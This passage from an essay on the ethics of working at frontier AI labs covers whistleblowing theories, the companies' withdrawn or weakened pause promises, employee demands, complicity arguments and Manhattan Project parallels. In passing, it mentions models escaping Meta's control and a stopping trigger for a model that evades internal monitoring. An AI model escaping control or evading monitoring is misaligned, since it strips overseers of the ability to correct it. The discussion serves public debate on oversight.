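Michael Davis, another philosopher, criticised this account in his 1996 paper *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. He argued that De George treats the whistleblower as a bystander who can prevent harm without great sacrifice, whereas real whistleblowers usually suffer badly and seldom prevent harm. Many reveal a wrong when there is no harm left to prevent. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol, who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather and later told the official inquiry what had happened. Most people regard Boisjoly as a model whistleblower,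 although he testified after the seven astronauts had died.

Davis proposed that whistleblowers speak out mainly to avoid complicity. On his theory, employees must reveal what they know if:

1. they learned it through their work for the organisation;
2. they belong to the organisation voluntarily;
3. they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak out;
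5. they are justified in both beliefs;
6. both beliefs are true.

He does not require them to complain internally first, or to have any prospect of success.

Both philosophers were mainly thinking of employees who know something the public doesn't. AI companies are unusual because staff such as Evan Hubinger have already described the danger publicly, and his chief executive signed the petition. Employees can also object when no one has broken a rule. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned without accusing Anthropic of misconduct.

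De George's second and third conditions are hard to apply here. An Anthropic engineer who tells a manager that the technology might be catastrophic will probably hear that the manager is worried too. They disagree about whether to carry on, and they could discuss that for years without exhausting the internal channels. To follow the spirit of the rule, the engineer could ask for a particular decision in writing and set a deadline for the answer. The fourth condition is even harder to meet, since no document can prove that a system nobody has built will escape control, and well-informed insiders disagree enormously about the odds. So De George's rule probably permits a worried employee to speak out after raising the concern internally, but doesn't require it. It also gives little reason to avoid signing a petition that the employer has endorsed, because signing neither embarrasses the firm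 nor reveals its secrets.

Formal complaint procedures won't help much either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) commits the company to letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously, investigating promptly, protecting those who report from retaliation and updating the board every quarter. These are good protections, and in March 2026 Anthropic (2026) also described a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But an engineer who thinks the policy itself permits too much has no breach to report, and has to approach managers or directors as a critic.

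Davis's theory fits better in one way, because it doesn't require the wrong to be illegal or secret. Imposing a serious risk on billions of people without their consent could be a moral wrong even if the disaster never happened. But the remedy he proposes is disclosure, and there is little left to disclose. A pretraining engineer who publicly warns that the work might kill everyone, but keeps doing it, contributes as much as before. If complicity is the problem, the engineer has to either quit or get the employer to agree to change the work.

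Neither theory shows that it is wrong to petition the government before approaching one's employer. An engineer could do both on the same day. Petitioning the government without ever raising the matter at work is much harder to defend.

### The companies' own promises to pause

On 10 August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, quoting a promise from each of their companies and asking them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development (Sanders, 2026). His approach would suit employees too, since asking an employer to keep its word requires no theory of whistleblowing. But the status of the three promises varies widely.

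In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale them up outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirm that the old policy included a commitment to pause. But Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Firstpost reports that the company removed this clause, citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Sanders was therefore asking Amodei to keep a promise that Anthropic had withdrawn more than five months earlier.

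Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to convince anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the protections it expected to need, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to provide. In the policy, the company added that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

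These are serious reasons, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult. Employees who joined partly because of the promise have a fair complaint. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company used that freedom when it delayed pretraining in November, but the old pledge did not require it to.

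In 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. It came close to invoking this promise days before Sanders wrote, when internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI slowed the release and informed the White House. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) describes this as the first time a major lab had voluntarily held a model back over cyber risk. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI did invoke the threshold and locked the model down, but that Altman still intended to release it soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

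So the promise seems to have gained roughly four weeks, much less than Sanders wanted. It also had a weakness from the start, because in the same 2025 framework OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Also in 2025, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if it assessed that a frontier model had reached its critical risk threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. Meta does not appear to have invoked this commitment. The company makes the assessment itself, and it can keep developing even a critical model if it decides that it can mitigate the risk. Meta has admitted that its models escaped its control, but it could still consistently maintain that they were nowhere near the threshold.

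Senator Bernie Sanders declared that AI had "reached a critical threshold", but The Next Web points out that the companies' promises depend on their own internal thresholds, not his. In September, his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* claimed that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its promises, which is a little harsh on OpenAI. Sanders's planned bill would pause development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

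Employees are better placed than Sanders to press the companies on these thresholds. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular security clearance. Employees can ask who decided that a model was below a threshold and on what evidence, and can recognise a bad answer.

### What staff could ask for

A researcher who wants more safety work could start by asking their employer to give it more computing power. Mowshowitz likes the idea of requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on alignment and safety, one of several options proposed by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for capability research, 5% for safety research and 35% to serve customers. Moving 15 points from capabilities to safety would quadruple the safety researchers' share and cut the capability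 researchers' share by a quarter, so the company would also slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as safety. Managers could meet the target by relabelling work that mostly improves the product, so staff should also ask for a written definition. They should ask for regular figures too, because OpenAI reportedly failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised.

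Staff could also ask for a published stopping condition. In November, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His employees could ask what evidence would change his mind. A useful answer would specify the test, the result that would trigger a stop, who would judge it and which work would stop. For example, a company might promise that if a model evaded internal monitoring, the company would suspend pretraining until outside evaluators agreed that engineers had found and fixed the cause.

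Because Anthropic has withdrawn a promise, its staff could also ask for six months' notice before the company weakens a stopping condition, which would give them time to object or leave. The company can publish a change to its scaling policy as late as the day the change takes effect. The board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, but the company need not warn employees or the public in advance.

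A company that won't slow down alone might promise to slow down if certain rivals do. Anthropic has made promises of this kind for models that could replace its whole research staff or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can show catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their precautions, delaying its own development if necessary. If it is clearly well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. But the policy names no rivals, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply.

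If three companies each promise to slow down once the other two have done so, all three can race forever without breaking their word. A better promise would be to slow down on a set date if the other two have published the same promise by then. Company lawyers would probably worry about antitrust law, which is another reason for staff to ask their employers to seek a narrow exemption.

Outside inspection may be the easiest request to win. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, so employees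 at other companies can ask their employers to do what a direct competitor already does. Inspectors would also make the other promises easier to trust. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the companies' temporary changes of pace in an interview with Fortune (2026), but said that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

The last request is that the company stop lobbying against regulation, or better still, lobby for it.

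### Asking the company to lobby for rules

A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but a law could slow its rivals too. Employees who press their employer to lobby for such a law influence the company directly and the government through it. They also deprive executives of their best excuse, which is competition. Competition may explain why a company can't slow down alone, but it is a poor reason to oppose a rule that would also bind its competitors.

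A company with a reputation for caution may still lobby for weak laws. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably made it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Other safety advocates were also angry, and within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas and should not shield companies from liability. Employees can now hold the company's lobbyists to this much better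 position, and they could ask to see the next draft before lawmakers do.

Anthropic's scaling policy gives employees another way to check on the company. Anthropic may conclude that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, but justify continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case, its risk report must describe what it did to encourage appropriate regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. An employee with access to the full report can compare its account of those efforts with the bills the company supported.

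Some people who want slower development still think it is futile to blame single companies. They argue that a firm that makes a large sacrifice loses ground to its rivals and may have to lay off the people who wanted it to behave well. The danger remains almost as great, and campaigners have to start again with the next firm. They think activists should focus on government, and judge companies mainly by whether they lobby for or against common rules.

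This is a strong reply to anyone who wants one company to stop completely, although the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the situation is now dangerous enough to make stopping alone rational. It has little force against most of the other requests, because admitting outside inspectors would set a company back far less than leaving the race, and a promise to slow down alongside rivals requires little of it until the rivals join. The reply even supports asking a company to change its lobbying.

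Pressure on one company can also help to produce common rules. Anthropic says that the principles behind its 2023 policy and its rivals' similar policies helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union, which now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the companies did adopt their policies before the legislators acted. The laws mostly required companies to write plans that the leading ones were already writing. But a legislature would find it much harder to turn one company's six-week delay into a rule for everyone.

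## Does it excuse the work that others would do it anyway?

A drug dealer may defend his work by saying that his customers would otherwise buy from somebody else. This is a stock example of a bad excuse, yet people who build AI often say something similar. Jacob Coxon said that his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening, and Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else might develop it instead. Anyone who rejects the dealer's excuse but accepts the engineer's needs to explain how the two cases differ.

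The dealer's excuse depends on a factual claim, that quitting would change nothing, and a moral claim, that harmful work is permissible if quitting would change nothing. He could be wrong about the market, and even if he is right, it could still be wrong for him to sell.

### How much would quitting change?

Suppose the dealer sells 100 doses a week, and that when he quits his rivals sell an extra 80. Quitting then prevents 20 doses a week, or about a thousand a year. In general:

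difference made = own contribution × (1 − share replaced)

The dealer's factual claim is true only if other dealers would replace 100% of his sales. If they would replace 80%, the claim is false, though he may well feel that it is nearly true. They can also replace more than 100%, for instance if rivals fighting over his corner attract new customers, and then his quitting does harm.

The share of work that others would do anyway is harder to estimate for an AI researcher, because hiring her replacement may take a researcher away from another company. Imagine a researcher who does 100 units of capability work a year. She quits, and her company hires someone who does 90, so her manager thinks she was 90% replaceable. But the new hire would otherwise have done 85 units at a rival, which fills that post with someone from outside the industry who does 75. Each company has lost 10 units, so the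 industry has replaced only 80% of her work. If the outsider could do only 30 units, the share would fall to 35%. An employee who considers only who would replace her at her own company will therefore tend to overestimate how replaceable she is.

Salaries suggest that capable replacements are scarce. One commenter said Anthropic offers mid-level engineers about $550,000 a year, which a company would be unlikely to do if thousands of people could do the job nearly as well for half the pay.

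Leading researchers are probably much harder to replace than mid-level engineers. Small teams have made some of the field's most important advances, sometimes in directions that were unpopular until they worked. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. We can't know whether, if he had chosen another project, someone else would have had the same idea a month later or the field would have developed quite differently.

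A leading researcher usually makes advances happen sooner. If a rival would have found the same method six months later, the researcher's work leaves the world six months less to prepare for it. That is a large effect to someone who thinks AI may start improving itself within two to four years. The effect also reaches well beyond one company, since rivals copy a method once they have seen it work.

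The claim that quitting changes nothing also fits badly with other things AI staff say. Samin writes that dozens of people do capability work at Anthropic because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong about the effect. But they aren't using the dealer's excuse, because they believe their work makes a difference for the better. Someone who says both that the work changes nothing and that it helps a careful company win contradicts himself, unless the work affects which company builds the technology first but not how soon it is built.

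The formula also applies to the good that work does. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post about whether to join a frontier lab, credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research but doubts that one extra researcher would improve the odds much. A researcher who discounts the harm in their work by 80% because others would do it anyway should also ask how much of the good others would have done.

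### Glover on small harms and side effects

Sometimes one person's refusal to do the work makes no difference, or too small a difference for anyone to notice. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, later published in Polish in the journal *Etyka* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover replies that if this is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse, since someone will always be willing to work even as a hired killer.

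In one thought experiment about small harms, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they return with troubled consciences. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), but the villagers are exactly as hungry as before.

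Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like mine add up to one noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it, even if my share is unnoticeable. He calls this the principle of divisibility. The bandits stole 10,000 beans, and each bandit's share equals a whole lunch, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains in a course summary of the paper.

Extinction either happens or doesn't, so it is more like an election result than like lost lunches, which come in degrees. Glover accepts that a vote which cannot decide an election has no effect on who wins. But AI engineers do not know how close they are to the point of no return. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that people who don't know how close they are to such a threshold should consider the chance that their own act decides the outcome. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, a customer who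 buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and so adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, objects that real supply chains have so much slack that one purchase is much less likely to trigger anything. An AI company may have slack too. If it is short of chips, it might finish its next model on the same day with or without one more engineer. The objection is fair for many engineers, but not for those whose job is to get more out of each chip.

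Glover is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their results, so he does not think an act is wrong if it makes no difference at all. But he thinks people who use this excuse usually forget the side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead. Taking the job makes it more respectable among colleagues who admire him, and refusing it on principle makes it slightly less so, whereas applicants who were turned down would only have complained about the job market. Refusing also lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

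Glover warns that anyone who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible without getting fired has to keep up a lie for years, and may find it hard to stop the dishonesty from spreading to the rest of their life.

Some side effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and causes more sales. Glover calls these spirals. A resignation might start or sustain one, but he admits that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

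He also admits that side effects may favour taking the job if the scientist has no influence, a large family and almost no other prospects. On this view, a chemist may take the job if a dozen unscrupulous people want it, but not if nobody else does, although the work would be the same. What we ought to do often depends on other people, so this is less perverse than it looks. For example, a swimmer has no duty to dive in after a drowning child if a lifeguard has almost reached her.

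Glover considers a more practical objection, that his view would do harm if it became popular because most people do not reason subtly and tend to favour themselves when judging whether the excuse applies to them. He replies that people are not as dim as this suggests, and that the harm would partly correct itself. If many people stopped voting, for example, intelligent consequentialists would notice and see more reason to vote. He adds that someone could consistently hold a moral view that required them to practise it in secret. Secrecy is no longer an option for AI companies, where this reasoning is already common. Thousands of well-paid people in the industry may each decide that their own work makes no difference, so it probably needs a stricter rule than Glover's.

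### Parfit and Kutz on harm that people do together

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Judging each shot only by its own effects, which Parfit considers a mistake, would imply that neither gunman did wrong, because the man would have died anyway.

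Most people already think something like this about taxes. Klosko, a political philosopher, gives the example of a citizen who owes a few thousand dollars to a government that spends hundreds of billions. Nobody would miss the money, and the citizen's family could use it, but few of us would accept that as a reason not to pay.

Parfit's principle is hard to apply when enough substitutes are waiting. He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose it takes 100 engineers to build a dangerous model, and another 300 are ready to step in. If all 100 refused, the others would still build it. The smallest group that could prevent it therefore has 301 members, at least 201 of whom have so far done nothing, and it seems odd to blame them. If only 50 people were waiting, 51 of the engineers already at work could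 stop the project by refusing together. The principle therefore applies most clearly where skilled people are scarce, as they seem to be in frontier AI development.

Christopher Kutz avoids the problem of the queue in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in what causes it, "independently of the actual difference I make". One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that any single crew could have stayed behind without noticeably changing the result, but the crews shared a plan and each did its part. Those who stood ready to fly but did not take part in the raid are not answerable for it under his principle.

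AI engineers can reply that the comparison is unfair because the crews meant to burn a city, whereas staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to build a useful product and none of them is trying to cause extinction. This is a better defense for a junior engineer who has never taken the danger seriously than for Evan Hubinger's colleagues, if he is right that they earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. People who join a project knowing its dangers are normally held responsible for them, even if they hope to avoid them.

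A better objection is that someone can be accountable for an act without being wrong to do it. An aid agency that pays a warlord to let food through is complicit in his rule but may still be right to pay. Kutz's argument shows that an engineer can't escape responsibility on the grounds that others would do the work, but not that the engineer should leave, which depends on what else the work achieves.

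### Williams's chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case of someone deciding whether to take a job that would otherwise go to someone worse. George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work. He and his wife have small children and depend on her job, which puts a strain on the family. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

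If only results matter, George should clearly accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what we could prevent others from doing. He argues that requiring George to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans make that useful treats him as a channel for other people's projects, and so attacks his integrity.

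Glover replies that this can be a way of keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and a visitor can save nineteen by shooting one himself. If the visitor says he simply can't do it, Glover sees an admirable trait that has too strong a hold on him. If the visitor says he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even if it means not saving the nineteen, Glover thinks he values his own virtue too highly. Glover argues that we can admire a person's character and still think they chose wrongly.

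He also doubts that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a strong feeling. Someone might be revolted by animal experiments, think about what medicine has gained from them, and conclude that the reaction was exaggerated.

Williams's argument also protects George only because he already objects to the weapons, so it gives an engineer who enjoys pretraining and has never felt uneasy about it no reason to refuse. If integrity were the only objection to the work, the people least troubled by it would be the freest to do it. Even for worried engineers, the argument is probably better read as permitting refusal than as requiring it. An engineer who objects to capability work on grounds of conscience may refuse it without first proving that refusal would make the world safer. But George would have slowed the research by taking the job, and if an engineer could really do the same, it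 would be harsh to condemn them for accepting for that reason. Even *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of weapons work, argues only for limited exceptions to the usual rules.

### When many people reason alike

Workers are harder to replace when many leave at once. Suppose 100 engineers each do one unit of work. If one quits, the company can replace 95% of the lost work, so it loses 0.05 units. If all 100 quit, it runs out of good applicants and can replace only 30%, so it loses 70 units. That is 0.7 units per engineer, fourteen times the loss when one quits alone. Each engineer can therefore be right that quitting alone would achieve almost nothing, even though quitting together could eliminate most of the company's output.

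An engineer who decides alone usually takes the other 99 decisions as given. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake if the others are weighing the same facts in the same way. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. If your colleagues share your training and your fears, your decision to quit is evidence that many of them are deciding the same, even if none of you have discussed it. A related view holds that you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone who shares your way of reasoning, much as two identical calculators must give the same answer to the same sum.

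Critics reply that an act can be good news without having a good effect. A man who skips a blood test because he dreads the result does not become healthier. If the other engineers will decide as they do regardless, your resignation may be evidence about them, but it won't make any of them leave. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, and an engineer should not rely heavily on either side. The dispute matters less when colleagues can see each other's choices, because one resignation may then cause others, as in Glover's spirals.

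Carlsmith takes these theories seriously. In a note to his essay, he says a simple reason not to work at a company that does net harm is that a new employee will probably add to whatever the company is already doing. Even when someone's own work does enough good to outweigh that, he accepts that the job might still be wrong, either because it breaks a moral rule or because one person's choice is correlated with other people's. He doesn't try to settle the matter, and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. His answer is honest but weak, because people are rarely impartial about their friends.

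In the same note, he mentions theories on which people should follow the policy they would have chosen if they had known less about their own position. Suppose an engineer will work for one of four companies but doesn't yet know which. She knows that the staff of each will think theirs is the most careful, and that at most one group can be right. A rule that lets people build whenever they believe their own company is the most careful would allow all four to race. She would probably choose a stricter rule, perhaps one that also required outsiders to agree.

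Carlsmith resists the conclusion that Anthropic should therefore stop alone. He points out that some developers seem determined to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic might use, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision to stop as part of a decision they will share. This is so even though the race may look like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

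He is right about those developers, but if the worried engineers at several leading companies reason the same way, their joint refusal could slow frontier AI development even while unworried developers carry on. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much of the important work the engineers who refused had been doing.

Quitting is also not obviously the best shared policy. If everyone who fears the technology leaves, only people who don't fear it will remain. The worried engineers might do better to stay, find out how many colleagues agree, and refuse certain work together once there are enough of them. The Anthropic capability researcher who would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way is already close to this approach. People in that position would still need to tell each other.

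Fairness is another reason to keep to a shared refusal. Glover thinks that someone who won't help push a car wrongs the others by making them push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off. Pomona College notes that people who care about fairness may think it is bad to leave the effort to others even if this doesn't add to their burden. But an engineer who takes a job that others have given up on principle leaves the sacrifice to them and also undoes what it achieved.

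### Where the drug comparison fails

Anthropic's defenders argue that a careful company should lead, which is something like a drug dealer claiming that his product is safer than his rivals' and that he sells it to keep them out of the market. An ordinary dealer makes neither claim, so a fairer comparison is a dealer who tests his supply. Suppose one in 10,000 of his doses kills, against three in 10,000 of his rivals'. If he sells 100 doses a week, he causes about two deaths every four years. If he quit and his rivals sold 80 of those doses, they would cause about five deaths in the same period, so he saves lives by staying in business.

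The earlier formula now needs the two levels of harm:

harm prevented by quitting = own contribution × (own harm per unit − share replaced × rivals' harm per unit)

A drug dealer who quits prevents harm only if his doses would have done more harm than the ones that replace them. If rivals replace 80% of his doses, he does less harm by staying when theirs are more than 1.25 times as deadly as his. Many of us would still hesitate to call him a benefactor, partly because we would have only his word for the purity of his supply. An AI company's claim to be more careful than its rivals is hard to check for the same reason, since the company usually knows far more about its own models than outsiders do.

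Few dealers campaign for laws that would shrink their own trade, either, and one who sincerely did would have a much better claim to be making the best of a bad situation. At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, Dario Amodei repeated his call for slower AI development, while the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive advised the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The strength of this defence depends on the lobbying, so it is of little use to staff whose employers oppose binding rules.

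In another respect, the comparison makes AI companies look better than they should. People who buy drugs usually know they are taking a risk, even if addiction makes their consent doubtful, and they bear much of the harm themselves. Most of the people a superintelligence might kill have not agreed to take that risk, and many have never used an AI model.

### Is it more like murder?

Some critics of Anthropic draw a harsher comparison, to murder. One argued in an online exchange that nobody may murder a man just because others plan to, even if one's own attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. Likewise, the critic said, nobody may build a machine that might kill everyone just because others are building one.

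A defender of the general strategy, who did not claim to be sure that Anthropic's own conduct was right, replied that the cases differ in what would otherwise happen. The man normally lives if you don't murder him, but if a company doesn't build superintelligence, someone else may, and everyone may die anyway. The defender suggested comparing the company to a surgeon whose operation might kill a patient with a deadly illness but improves the patient's chance of survival.

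The critic answered that operating on a patient against his will is a serious wrong even if the odds favour surgery. The critic also distrusted the assumption that someone else will build the machine, comparing it to a general's claim that war is inevitable, which lets him avoid responsibility for starting one. Governments could still ban the largest training runs.

The critic and the defender drew different comparisons because they disagreed about when to follow simple moral rules. The critic thinks that everyone should refuse to build a doomsday machine because people are bad at predicting the consequences of exceptions. The defender thinks such rules developed in a world where doing nothing is usually safe, and that they may fail when doing nothing could also end in disaster. Even the defender agreed that a company would be highly reckless to push ahead if it alone could cause extinction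 and could eliminate the risk by stopping, so this defence also depends on what rivals would do.

Murder is a poor comparison for work that nobody intends to be fatal and that might prevent a worse disaster. Surgery is a better one, but it helps the companies less than the defender hoped. Doctors may operate without consent in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious and can't say what he wants. The companies could ask the public what it wants, but they have not done so.

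## Comparisons with the atomic bomb, tobacco and engineering

People who compare AI researchers with other workers often begin with the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists had to decide whether to keep working, and some also tried to influence what the government did with the bombs. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) told an audience that included many AI workers that people who fear AI and still build it seem to be in a similar position. He had recently met a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

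Nielsen, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos on projects unrelated to weapons, was uncomfortable drawing firm lessons. He thought it more useful to understand how the scientists saw their choices before judging them.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

In February 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion. He tried to forget the idea because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he feared that German scientists would be willing to make them, and after Hitler's army overran Poland he began experiments in Liverpool. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he wanted Britain to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. His reasoning resembles the argument for a careful AI company, but such a company wants to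 build its system first and use it, while Rotblat wanted only to deter his rival.

Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, in early 1944. The bomb took so much effort, even for the Americans, that he soon doubted Germany could build one during the war. In March, Rotblat recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), the project's head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked, but he kept working in case the Germans had found a shortcut. That October James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls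 him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear Germany would fail.

So even Rotblat stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt his reason for being there. His reason at least depended on a fact that spies could check. Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project as early as 1942, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, so the Allies had spent two years or more racing a rival that had nearly stopped. AI staff who stay because of less careful competitors are unlikely to get similar news, since those competitors keep releasing new models. The German case is therefore poor evidence that the AI race is imaginary, but it gives employees a good reason to write down in advance which fact would end their own reason for staying.

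Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they didn't leave too. The most common reason they gave was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Nielsen gives the example of Robert Wilson, a physicist who joined because of the Nazis and half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered. Wilson later regretted having carried on until the bombs fell on Japan.

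Rotblat couldn't persuade anyone by leaving. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the accusation was false, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit without voice. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could say publicly why he was resigning.

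According to Nielsen, Rotblat did not expect his departure to affect the project's success, and there is no sign that it did. Nielsen considers him a counterexample to the idea that taking part is fine whenever refusing would change nothing. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss nuclear dangers and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him. Nielsen concludes that moral choices can matter because of what they later lead to.

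That may be true of Rotblat's own life, but several of the most active campaigners after the war had stayed on the project to the end, so leaving was not necessary for later influence. He also said little in public about why he left until the 1980s, when a journal's editors pressed him to write about it. Even then, he admitted that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

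Two other scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Nielsen believes that both were trying to do the right thing and made a terrible error. Their example is a warning for any AI researcher tempted to leak a model's weights for the good of the world.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the Pacing the Frontier petition brought to mind the physicists who built the atomic bomb and signed a letter opposing nuclear weapons, but had little political influence. The scientists did have little influence in 1945, partly because officials kept their appeals from reaching the intended recipients.

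Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, finished the first major appeal on 11 June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they felt a duty to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger. They urged the government not to bomb Japan without warning, and suggested demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for a treaty. They thought other countries might take three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the United States.

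Franck's committee also warned that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without effective controls, and considered how to enforce a treaty. Inspectors could ration uranium ore, or allow unlimited production but track every pound mined. Lifland's proposal to audit how AI companies use their chips follows much the same logic.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. An aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, later described feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

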